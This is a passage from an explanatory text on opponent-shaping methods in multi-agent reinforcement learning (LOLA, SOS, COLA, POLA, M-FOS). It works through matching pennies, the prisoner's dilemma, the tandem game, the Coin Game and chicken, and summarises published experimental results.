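The new term is the product of two factors. The first, ∇_{θ²}V¹, gives the direction of change in the opponent's parameters that would most increase agent 1's expected return. The second, ∇_{θ¹}∇_{θ²}V², is a matrix of second derivatives that gives the effect of each change in agent 1's parameters on the opponent's learning step. Agent 1 uses the product to adjust its own parameters so that the opponent, in pursuing its own reward, moves in a direction that benefits agent 1.

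When both agents learn at once, the opponent's next step responds to agent 1's old policy, as Letcher and colleagues point out. The new policy can affect only the step after that, but the derivation treats it as affecting the next step.

### Matching pennies by hand

Suppose agent 1 shows heads with probability p and wins when the coins match, while agent 2 shows heads with probability q. They play many rounds but remember none of them. Their expected payoffs are

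$$V^1 = (2p-1)(2q-1), \qquad V^2 = -V^1.$$

Let p = 0.8, q = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The naive term for agent 1 is δ × 2(2q − 1), which is 0. Agent 2 shows each side of the coin with equal probability, so agent 1 does equally well whatever it shows, and a naive learner keeps p at 0.8.

But agent 1 is exposed, since agent 2 can gain by moving towards tails. The shaping term detects this:

- Agent 1's payoff rises with q at a rate of 2(2p − 1) = 1.2, so agent 1 would like agent 2 to show more heads.
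- Agent 2's slope in q is −2(2p − 1), which changes by −4 for each unit of p. Lowering p therefore weakens agent 2's reason to move towards tails.
- The term is 1.2 × (−4) × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.24.

Agent 1 moves from 0.8 to 0.56, most of the way to the equilibrium at 0.5. Agent 2's update in the same step is −0.12 under either rule. The table shows the pair's position after one step from a starting distance of 0.30.

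| Both agents use | New p | New q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| LOLA | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The value of η in this example is too large, because it gives a forecast of −0.1 for q, which is a probability and cannot be negative. With η at 0.1, the forecast is 0.38 and the shaping term is −0.048.

Policy prediction also moves p by −0.24 here, because the "anticipate" and "shape" corrections are always equal in a zero-sum game, where V² = −V¹. Keeping both would double the move and take p to 0.32, past the equilibrium. Matching pennies therefore shows how to calculate the shaping term but not how it differs from the anticipation term.

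Naive learning, policy prediction and LOLA give different results in the ultimatum game, which Hutter uses as an illustration. A proposer splits $10 either fairly, at $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and offering $2. The responder always accepts a fair split but may reject an unfair one, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the proposer is fair half the time, the responder accepts half the unfair offers, and η is 0.1. The responder's slope for accepting more unfair offers is +1 under naive learning, since $2 is better than nothing. Policy prediction reduces it to +0.8, because the responder expects slightly fewer unfair offers. Under LOLA the slope is −2.2, so the responder learns to reject more unfair offers. Rejecting more gives the proposer a reason to be fair, and LOLA's shaping term includes the responder's benefit from that.

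### Why the same term leads to tit-for-tat

Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. In a repeated game, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x after the opponent cooperates and with probability y after it defects. For simplicity, suppose also that the opponent is a memoryless naive learner that cooperates with probability c, and that returns are the average score per round.

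Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point but raises agent 1's chance of cooperating next time by x − y, which gains it an expected 2(x − y) points. The opponent's slope is therefore 2(x − y) − 1, and it learns to cooperate only if x − y is above ½. Agent 1 can make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent by raising x, lowering y, or both.

Naive learning lowers both x and y, because agent 1 assumes its opponent is fixed and so expects to lose a point each time it cooperates and get nothing back. The shaping term also lowers y, but it raises x. Both terms therefore make agent 1 more likely to defect after a defection, but they have opposite effects on what it does after cooperation. If the shaping term is strong enough to outweigh naive learning there, the agent ends up with tit-for-tat.

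The next table shows how this simplified game develops from an even start. Agent 1 uses LOLA, and δ and η are the same as in matching pennies. Both agents take steps of size δ.

| Updates | x: agent 1 cooperates after cooperation | y: agent 1 cooperates after defection | c: opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
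| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The opponent cooperates less at first. Once the gap between x and y exceeds ½, the opponent begins to gain from cooperating, although its own learning rule has not changed and it knows nothing about agent 1's learning rule.

Policy prediction cannot do this. A forecast of c changes how often agent 1 expects cooperating to lower its payoff, but never makes cooperating raise its payoff, so x keeps falling. Consistent with this, Letcher and colleagues found in experiments that LookAhead agents mostly defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

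### What the 2018 experiments found

Foerster and colleagues (2018) tested LOLA on repeated versions of both games. Because the agents remember only one round, a formula gives the exact return for any pair of policies, along with its exact first and second derivatives. A second version of LOLA estimates these derivatives from sampled games, as agents in more complicated environments must. Each figure comes from 50 training runs, and rewards are averages per round.

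| Learning rule | Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | Reward in the prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

Mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2, so the average rewards indicate that LOLA pairs cooperated almost throughout and naive pairs almost never did. These rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of naive pairs had cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, the average reward for naive pairs would have been higher, at about −1.8. The percentage probably gives some credit to policies that only partly resemble tit-for-tat.

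In matching pennies, naive learners drifted to nearly fixed choices, which an opponent can easily exploit, and their rewards swung widely. LOLA agents settled on choosing heads and tails with equal probability. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent takes into account that exploiting an opponent's mistake would leave it open to the opponent's next step.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, later reproduced the main result for policies stored as simple tables of probabilities. Once they had tuned the settings, LOLA agents with such policies reached tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. The agents succeeded much less reliably when neural networks represented the same policies.

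#### The price of sampling

LOLA did worse with sampled games because second derivatives are hard to estimate. The sampled version uses the formula

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^2 \Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_l^1\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a_l^2\mid s_l)\Big)^{\top}\Big],$$

where r²ₜ is the opponent's reward in round t, not a square. Each sum in large brackets describes how a change in one agent's parameters would have made its moves so far more or less likely. The formula is right on average, but it multiplies one noisy sum by another, and both grow as the game goes on. The agents therefore played batches of 4,000 games for each update.

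*DiCE* (2018) introduced a way to compute these derivatives automatically. A LOLA agent using it simulates the opponent's learning and differentiates through the simulation. This restores the dependency that the original method dropped and lets the agent look several steps ahead. In a comparison using five runs and batches of only 64 games, these agents learned to cooperate, while the original version did not learn stably. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later reported that the published code used a single random seed and that results varied greatly with other seeds. Its experiments identified noise in the second derivatives as the main problem.

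#### Against other learners

Foerster and colleagues also entered exact LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning and "Win or Learn Fast", which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it assumes that every opponent takes plain gradient steps and not all of these did. In matching pennies it finished near the middle, which makes sense because an agent at the equilibrium of a zero-sum game breaks even on average.

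### An arms race of forecasts?

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive. If both agents use LOLA, both assumptions are wrong. *COLA* (2022) examines this inconsistency. In second-order LOLA, an agent instead assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, and shapes that opponent's learning. This requires third derivatives, which are even noisier, so Foerster and colleagues tested it only with exact calculations. The table gives average rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the row agent's reward first.

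| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent earns more reward with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the three rules its opponent uses. If the opponent is a naive learner, the agent's switch to LOLA raises its own reward by 0.71 and the opponent's by 0.45. The opponent could then gain another half point by adopting LOLA too.

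A second-order LOLA agent, which looks one level deeper, does worse than an ordinary one. It scores −1.17 instead of −1.04 against a LOLA agent, and −1.46 instead of −1.28 against a naive agent. Foerster and colleagues took this to suggest that two LOLA agents might be in a stable equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules. However, they tested only three rules in one game and did not match two second-order agents against each other. They also warned that an adversary with a wider search than gradient methods allow might still exploit LOLA.

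### The Coin Game

The prisoner's dilemma gives agents a button for cooperation. In most environments, an agent has to cooperate through a long series of movements. Foerster and colleagues therefore used the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had introduced in 2017. (It is a different game from the one in which Raileanu and colleagues' partners collected coins for a shared reward.)

A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A new coin then appears at a random position. An agent always gains by taking the nearest coin, but if both do so, half the coins they collect are the wrong colour and their points average zero. Both score higher if each takes only coins of its own colour.

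The policies were recurrent neural networks, which have a memory, and the agents had to estimate all derivatives from sampled games. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters learned to pick up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time.

#### When the agent has to estimate the opponent

In the variant without access to the opponent's parameters, each agent fitted a network to the other's actions, choosing the parameters that made those actions most probable:

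$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t \log\pi_{\theta^2}(a_t^2\mid s_t).$$

It then used this estimate in the LOLA update in place of the true θ². These agents picked up their own colour only about 60% of the time, and their training was less stable. Their score fell proportionally more than this percentage did. A coin adds 1 point to the pair's total if the agent of its colour takes it and subtracts 1 if the other agent does, so the average gain per coin falls from 0.6 to 0.2 points, compared with 0 for agents that ignore colour.

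Estimation causes two kinds of error. The first is variance. The agent sees only a sample of the opponent's choices, so its estimate fluctuates, as does the shaping term calculated from it. More data would reduce this variance. The second is bias, a consistent error in one direction, which can occur, for example, when the opponent has changed since it produced the data. To limit this bias, Foerster and colleagues kept refitting the model to recent actions, but using less data increases the variance.

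Another source of bias would remain even if the agent could predict every action perfectly. LOLA's update depends on how the opponent will learn, and two networks that behave identically can learn differently, so the opponent's actions alone don't reveal which update is correct. If the matching-pennies opponent with q = 0.5 stores q directly, the shaping term is −0.24. If it instead stores a number z and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), a small change in z near q = 0.5 changes q by only a quarter as much. That factor enters the shaping term twice, which reduces it to −0.015.

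Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA ill-specified when the agent has to infer the opponent's policy, because the update depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent that policy. They also got much worse results in their own Coin Game experiments on a 3 × 3 grid, where LOLA agents using the DiCE version, with full access to each other's parameters, soon learned to always defect. They caution that their setup differed too much for a direct comparison with the 2018 figures, but the 80% does not hold in every version of the game.

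### Influence without a message

LOLA is a way of learning, not a form of communication. When agent 1 changes its policy, agent 2 earns different rewards, which change what agent 2 learns. Agent 2 does not need to know that agent 1 is shaping it, or to believe anything agent 1 tells it. The tit-for-tat policies are not commitments either, because both agents can change them at the next update.

The influence works only if the opponent is learning in roughly the way agent 1 assumes. Suppose agent 1 has reached tit-for-tat in the simplified game above, and the opponent then stops learning and always cooperates. Agent 1 can no longer influence the opponent, and could earn 0 per round by defecting. But the shaping term still exactly cancels the naive term, so agent 1 keeps cooperating and earns −1 per round.

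Agent 1 must know the opponent's parameters, rewards, learning rule and learning rate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still lists the assumed learning rule, the noisy derivatives and the focus on the immediate effect on the opponent's learning among LOLA's main limitations. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) also notes that LOLA typically needs second derivatives and knowledge of how the other agent learns.

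### What if agents published their parameters?

In the experiments with full access, the researchers' software gave each agent the other's parameters. Agents that belonged to different owners would have to publish their parameters, which would be a much more complete form of intention broadcasting than an announcement such as "I am taking aisle A".

A published policy, like a commitment to a random choice, gives the probability of each action but not which action the agent will take. It also goes out of date at the next learning step, so LOLA uses it as the starting point for a forecast. An agent would have to publish its policy again after every update to keep it current. That means five numbers for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it could mean thousands or millions for a neural network.

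Published parameters are easier to check than a promise, because the agent's actions will eventually reveal a policy that does not match them. But this checks only behaviour, and as the sigmoid example shows, an agent could publish a network that acts exactly as its own does but learns at a very different rate. A LOLA agent that relied on it would shape its opponent's learning too much or too little. The 2018 experiments did not test dishonest disclosure.

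If the Coin Game results generalize, two agents can both gain by honestly publishing their parameters, since pairs with access to each other's parameters earned more than pairs that had to estimate them. The experiment did not include a pair in which only one agent revealed its parameters, so it does not separate the gain from revealing parameters from the gain from seeing the opponent's.

#### Reading the policy before each move

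Hutter studied a stronger kind of openness, in which agents can use each other's policies when choosing an action as well as when learning. Each agent predicts how the other will act towards it and responds to that prediction. If both always did this, they would predict each other's predictions forever, so each must ignore the other at least one time in a thousand.

These agents played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 30 each and mutual defection 10. After 1,000 updates, LOLA agents averaged about 29, although they had no earlier rounds to reward or punish. They had learned a version of tit-for-tat that responds to the opponent's predicted move instead of its last one. Naive learners could read each other equally well but learned to defect. Even when Hutter started them close to the cooperative policy, they began to cooperate less after a few hundred updates.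 Openness made cooperation possible in this game, but the agents also had to take account of each other's learning.

Openness was much less helpful in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 30 each. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither does, both get −30. Each driver therefore wants the other to swerve, and an agent that can read and shape its opponent may be able to make that happen. Hutter varied η, which sets how large a learning step the agent expects from its opponent. A LOLA agent with η at 3 averaged 33.0 against one with η at 1, which got 9.8. But an agent with η at 10 got 0 against an opponent with η at 1, which got nearly 40. When both agents used the simpler Taylor version with a large η, each could expect that going straight would force the other to swerve, and both went straight.

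## Where does LOLA fail, and what repairs it?

Drivers who each expect the other to swerve will crash, and LOLA agents can make the same mistake in much tamer games. Letcher and colleagues imagine a tandem whose two riders face in opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem runs smoothly only if x is close to −y, but both riders find it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make as small as possible, are

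$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

A naive rider one follows the slope 2(x + y) − 2, and rider two's slope is the same. Both therefore come to rest when x + y = 1, where their losses add up to 0. (They would do better at x + y = ½, with a total of −½, but each rider could then gain by pedalling a little harder.)

A LOLA rider also considers how the other will respond. Rider one's loss rises with y, so it wants rider two to ease off, and it can bring this about by pedalling harder itself. With a look-ahead rate of η, the learning rate that an agent assumes for its opponent, the original LOLA rule gives rider one the slope

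$$2(x+y) - 2 - 4\eta(x+y),$$

which is zero when x + y = 1/(1 − 2η). If η is 0.1, both riders rest at x + y = 1.25, and their total loss is 0.625.

A single step shows how LOLA can leave both riders worse off when both use it. Suppose both start at 0.5 with a loss of 0, and their step size is also 0.1. The shaping term moves rider one to 0.54. A naive rider two would ease off to 0.492, and rider one's loss would fall to −0.015. But rider two also uses LOLA, so it moves to 0.54 too, and each rider ends up with a loss of 0.086. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

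The paper's version of LOLA keeps the "anticipate" correction that the original rule dropped, which makes the results slightly worse. Over 300 training runs with η at 0.1, LOLA riders had an average loss of 4/9 each. A smaller η reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, and in this setup it also slows learning because η sets the step size too.

LOLA's general problem is that it can push agents away from a stable fixed point, roughly the multi-agent counterpart of the bottom of a valley. Naive learners would stay at such a point, but LOLA's shaping term is usually nonzero there.

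### Fading out the shaping term

Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, is Letcher and colleagues' repair. It starts from LookAhead, their name for policy prediction, and adds a fraction p of LOLA's shaping term. With p at 0 the agents use LookAhead, and with p at 1 they use LOLA. The algorithm chooses p afresh at every step, taking the smaller of two limits:

1. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead step, it may cancel at most a fraction a of that step. Otherwise the first limit is 1.
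2. If the agents' naive slopes are small, which suggests that a fixed point is near, p may not exceed the squared length of the list of slopes. "Small" means a length below a chosen number b. Otherwise the second limit is also 1.

Suppose the riders are at x + y = 1.1, with η at 0.1 and both a and b at 0.5. The LookAhead term makes each rider ease off with a strength of 0.16, while the full shaping term makes each push harder with a strength of 0.44. LOLA adds the two, so the riders push harder and x + y moves further from 1. In SOS, the first rule limits p to 0.18 and the second limits it to 0.08. At p = 0.08, the shaping term shrinks to 0.035, so the riders ease off. In the tandem experiments, SOS riders always reached x + y = 1.

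Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS can settle only at fixed points of the game, and that it converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and its learning rate is small enough. It also almost never settles at a saddle, a point that is a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another. These guarantees cover games with any number of players, provided the losses are smooth and not flat in any direction around the fixed point. But they are local, so they don't ensure that agents get near a stable fixed point, or that the one they find is a good one.

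That limitation matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If the shaping term faded whenever the agents approached it, they could get stuck there. To avoid poor fixed points, Letcher and colleagues set b at only 0.1 in this game, which kept the safeguard off for most of the way to a fixed point. SOS agents then mostly learned tit-for-tat and had average losses close to 1, almost the same as LOLA agents, but this success depended partly on the choice of b.

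The original version of SOS also calculates a single p for all the agents, which requires them to coordinate. Hutter let each agent calculate its own p, which preserves the convergence guarantee, and then compared SOS with LOLA in the tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent.

Against a naive opponent, with η and the step size at 0.1, x + y settles at about 1.11. The LOLA rider's force x still rises by 0.022 at every step, and the naive rider's force y falls by the same amount. The game has no limit on either force, so the LOLA rider keeps gaining at the naive rider's expense.

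Two owners choosing learning rules for their agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each gains by switching to LOLA. SOS solves the problem if one designer controls both agents, but competing owners would need some way to agree to use it.

### Learning updates that agree with each other

SOS limits the damage from a LOLA agent's mistaken assumption that its opponent is naive, but it does not correct the assumption. Second-order LOLA instead assumes that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA, which is wrong if both agents use second-order LOLA. *COLA* examines what happens as the order increases without limit. If the updates converge, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's step.

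LOLA's updates do not always settle down as the order of reasoning rises. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, a naive rider at x + y = 1 leaves its force unchanged, while a LOLA rider increases its force by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order rider by 28. A rider at each higher order pushes harder because it expects the other rider to push harder too.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, avoids climbing through the levels. It looks directly for two update rules, f₁ and f₂, that satisfy

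$$f_1 = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)$$

for every pair of policies. Each rule is a neural network that takes both agents' parameters and returns one agent's next step. Training samples many pairs of parameters and adjusts the networks to shrink the gap between the two sides of each equation. This needs no more than second derivatives. The finished networks then train the agents' policies.

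COLA performed much better than LOLA at high look-ahead rates. In matching pennies, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge at these rates, while COLA converged faster than at lower ones. In the ultimatum game, COLA was the only method tested that reliably led to the fair split at high rates, although every method led to the unfair split at low rates.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best possible total, with a noisy strategy that only resembled tit-for-tat. This result is hard to credit to consistency, because the networks did not solve the consistency equations well in this game. At the lower rate, COLA's average error was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA. At the higher rate, it was about 1, still far below fourth-order LOLA's 381.

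#### Does consistency cure the arrogance?

Earlier work had suggested that LOLA leaves stable fixed points because its agents misjudge each other. *COLA* disproves this with the tandem game, where riders with mutually consistent updates can still leave every stable fixed point. The equations have more than one solution, but the one that higher orders of LOLA approach at low rates is simple enough to work out by hand. The riders rest where

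$$(x+y)^2 - (x+y) = 2\eta,$$

and their total loss is 4η. The table compares the rules at a look-ahead rate of 0.1.

| Rule that both riders use | x + y at rest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mutually consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| LOLA, original rule | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| LOLA, exact version | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| LOLA, Taylor version with both corrections | 1.33 | 0.89 |

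Exact LOLA is the fairest comparison, because the consistency equations also avoid the Taylor approximation. Consistency roughly halves the loss, so LOLA's mistaken belief accounts for only part of the harm. One likely reason for the rest is timing. A consistent rider still calculates the effect of pushing harder as if the other rider could respond within the same step, although the other will not see the change until the next one.

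Each rider also still tries to reduce only its own loss. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes that goal by adding a weighted share of the other agent's loss. If both riders give the other's loss the same weight as their own, SOS takes them to x + y = ½. Their total loss falls to −½, lower than under any rule in the table.

This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so a rider would gain by going back to caring only about itself. To deal with selfish opponents, Qiao and colleagues let each agent adjust its weight as it learns, taking into account how the other's weight has responded to its own. They also point out that in their stag hunt, LOLA and SOS agents tend to settle on the equilibrium that gives each agent 1, although another gives each agent 4. Preserving fixed points cannot solve this problem.

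### Same policy, different update

As the sigmoid example showed, LOLA's update also depends on how an agent stores its policy. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with two neural networks that had different weights but gave the same probabilities of cooperating. After one LOLA update, their policies were very different.

The cause is how gradient learning limits the size of a step. A gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the return minus a penalty for the distance moved. That distance is measured between parameters, so the same change in behaviour can have a different penalty depending on how the policy is parameterised.

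Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the distance between policies instead. Agent 1 looks for the new parameters ϑ that maximise

$$V^1\big(\vartheta,\ \hat\theta^2(\vartheta)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\vartheta}\big),$$

where D measures how much the action probabilities change and β_out sets the price of changing them. The forecast for the opponent comes from a similar problem:

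$$\hat\theta^2(\vartheta) = \arg\max_{\varphi}\Big[V^2(\vartheta,\varphi) - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\varphi}\big)\Big].$$

In the earlier matching-pennies example, with η at 0.1, LOLA forecasts that the opponent's probability of heads will fall from 0.5 to 0.38 if the opponent's parameter is the probability itself, but only to 0.49 if a sigmoid converts the parameter into the probability. With β_in at 3 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, POLA forecasts 0.40 in both cases.

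Zhao and colleagues proved that POLA has this invariance whenever each of the two problems has a single best answer. An agent that has to infer its opponent's policy can therefore store its model of that policy in any form. But solving both problems exactly is usually impractical, so the implemented versions take repeated gradient steps and are only approximately invariant.

#### POLA in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

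The first tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round. Zhao and colleagues varied the reward for cooperating and ran each method 20 times per setting. With policies stored in neural networks, LOLA failed to find tit-for-tat at the lower rewards, but POLA still found it. They also took policies stored as simple tables of probabilities and expressed them in different coordinates, which left the set of possible policies unchanged. LOLA then failed completely, while POLA kept most of its success.

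Zhao and colleagues defined "finding tit-for-tat" generously. A pair had to earn more than 80% of the best joint reward, and each agent had to cooperate less than 65% of the time after the other defected. An agent that always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates 60% of the time after defection meets the second condition, but with the payoffs used earlier it would not give a memoryless opponent enough reason to cooperate. They acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and report that the detailed probabilities support the same conclusion.

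The next test is more convincing because it includes an opponent that always defects. The agents had recurrent networks, so they could use the whole history of the game. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA pairs often learned permanent defection. POLA agents defected with high probability against the defector, so they had not learned to cooperate with everyone.

In the 3 × 3 Coin Game, where LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin, POLA agents mostly collected their own colour and came close to the best average score of ⅓ point per step. Against a program that always took the nearest coin, POLA agents scored close to 0, which is about the best score possible against it. When they had to model each other from observed actions, they cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game and about as much in the prisoner's dilemma. Even then, they did much better than LOLA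 agents with full access to each other's parameters.

The agents still relied on knowing the rules of the environment, which let them simulate games with their opponent model, and each update usually took many simulated games. POLA also doesn't fix the inconsistency, because each agent expects its opponent to take a simpler step than it actually does. COLA is still sensitive to how policies are stored. Zhao and colleagues leave combining POLA and COLA to future work.

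### Agents that read each other before they move

Agents can reciprocate even in a one-round game if, like Hutter's transparent agents, they can read each other's policies before they act. Four probabilities describe each of these agents. The first is how often it predicts the other's action before choosing its own. The others are how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and when it makes no prediction. Consider an agent that copies its prediction 99.9% of the time and otherwise cooperates. If its opponent cooperates with probability c, the agent cooperates with probability

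$$0.001 + 0.999\,c.$$

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, an opponent does far better by always cooperating with this agent than by always defecting. An opponent that always cooperates gets 30, while one that always defects gets 40 in the rare case that the agent makes no prediction and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10.03.

#### Which learners get there?

Naive learners drift away from this arrangement because cooperating slightly more often earns them more reward in the short run. Against an agent that copies almost perfectly but sometimes acts at random, a predicted defection can set off a chain of predicted retaliation. An agent avoids this by cooperating regardless of what it predicts. But as it does so more often, its opponent has less reason to cooperate, and the arrangement breaks down. The shaping term counteracts the drift by accounting for the value of preserving the opponent's incentive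 to cooperate.

LOLA pairs, SOS pairs and mixed pairs all learned to cooperate, most reliably when the look-ahead rate was about three times the actual learning rate. When the look-ahead rate was much smaller, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected, and when it was much larger, they relied on forecasts that reached too far ahead. The table gives the average payoffs of LOLA pairs after 1,000 updates, with an actual learning rate of 1. Mutual cooperation, or mutual swerving in chicken, gives each agent 30.

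| Look-ahead rate of both agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 23.9 | 19.7 |

LOLA agents also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when their look-ahead rates differed. When one agent used a rate of 3 and the other a rate of 1, they earned 29.4 and 29.6, so looking further ahead brought no advantage. An owner therefore has little reason to keep raising an agent's rate to exceed an opponent's. A rate of about 3 does well against every other rate tested.

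However, the cooperation did not fully settle. Payoffs kept fluctuating after the first 200 updates, and the two agents ended up in different roles. One often defected in the rare cases when it made no prediction, while the other was more forgiving and earned slightly less. Hutter also chose fairly large payoffs so that the shaping term would have a noticeable effect. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes that term about ten times as strong relative to naive learning, so the useful range of look-ahead rates would shift with the scale of the rewards. The experiments used exact payoffs and four-number policies, and they don't show whether large networks could learn the same thing from sampled games.

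Transparency achieved little in chicken. Two naive learners average 20, because one always swerves and the other always goes straight, and LOLA pairs in the table did hardly any better. At some intermediate look-ahead rates, mutual swerving was the most common outcome for LOLA pairs, but it never was for SOS pairs. An owner who knew these results would choose a rate of 3, which can exploit agents with either higher or lower rates. If both owners did, their agents would average 21.2 instead of the 30 they could get by both swerving.

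SOS did not prevent crashes either. With the Taylor approximation and a high look-ahead rate, two SOS agents could both learn to go straight, just as two LOLA agents could. The safeguard keeps an SOS agent's step in line with the LookAhead step, but here the LookAhead step is wrong. When both drivers are going straight, each driver's LookAhead step is based on a forecast that the other is about to swerve, so it can push the driver towards going straight even though a naive learner would start to swerve.

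## Can agents shape others without knowing how they learn?

LOLA and its repairs all rely on a formula for the opponent's next learning step, so they can fail badly when the formula doesn't fit the opponent. An agent can instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes another learner. Suppose robot two tries a different plan each month, such as driving through aisle A every day, or blocking it for a week and then easing off. If it counts its crates at the end of each month and repeats the plans that brought in the most, it will learn when blocking gets it more crates, even if it never works out how robot one learns.

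### A game in which each move is a whole game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, turned this idea into a method called M-FOS. It places one game inside another. The inner game is the ordinary one, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One step of the outer game is a whole episode of the inner game:

1. The shaper sees the policies that both agents used in the last episode.
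2. It chooses its policy for the next episode, which counts as a single move in the outer game.
3. The agents play the episode, and the shaper's return from it is the reward for that move.
4. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule.

After T episodes, both agents start again from random policies. The shaper then adjusts θ, the weights of the network that picks its policies, to raise its total return over all the episodes,

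$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R^1(\phi^1_t, \phi^2_t)\Big],$$

where φ¹ and φ² are the two agents' policies in episode t and R¹ is the shaper's return. The opponent's learning is now just part of how the outer game responds to a move. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore handle it without second derivatives. Lu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and also a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations.

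In the small games, the shaper still sees the opponent's exact policy, but it doesn't know the opponent's rewards or learning rule. In the Coin Game, it sees only the record of play.

The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2.

| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
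| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned only −1.30 against the same naive learner, although it had a perfect model of how that learner would update. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse than M-FOS because it looks only one step ahead, while M-FOS can accept a lower reward now for an advantage many updates later.

The naive learner scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between defecting outright and a milder policy that made cooperation worthwhile again. The learner moved only slightly towards its best reply after each episode, so it was always replying to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

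Foerster and colleagues had warned that an adversary searching more widely than gradient methods do might exploit LOLA. M-FOS did so, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO, it cooperated with LOLA, scoring −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. The table omits this result because it reports only the better of the two training methods for each opponent.

M-FOS also lost one contest. In a version of chicken where each driver receives −100 in a crash, it earned −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. LOLA tended to go straight after a single update, and M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each.

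#### What trial and error costs

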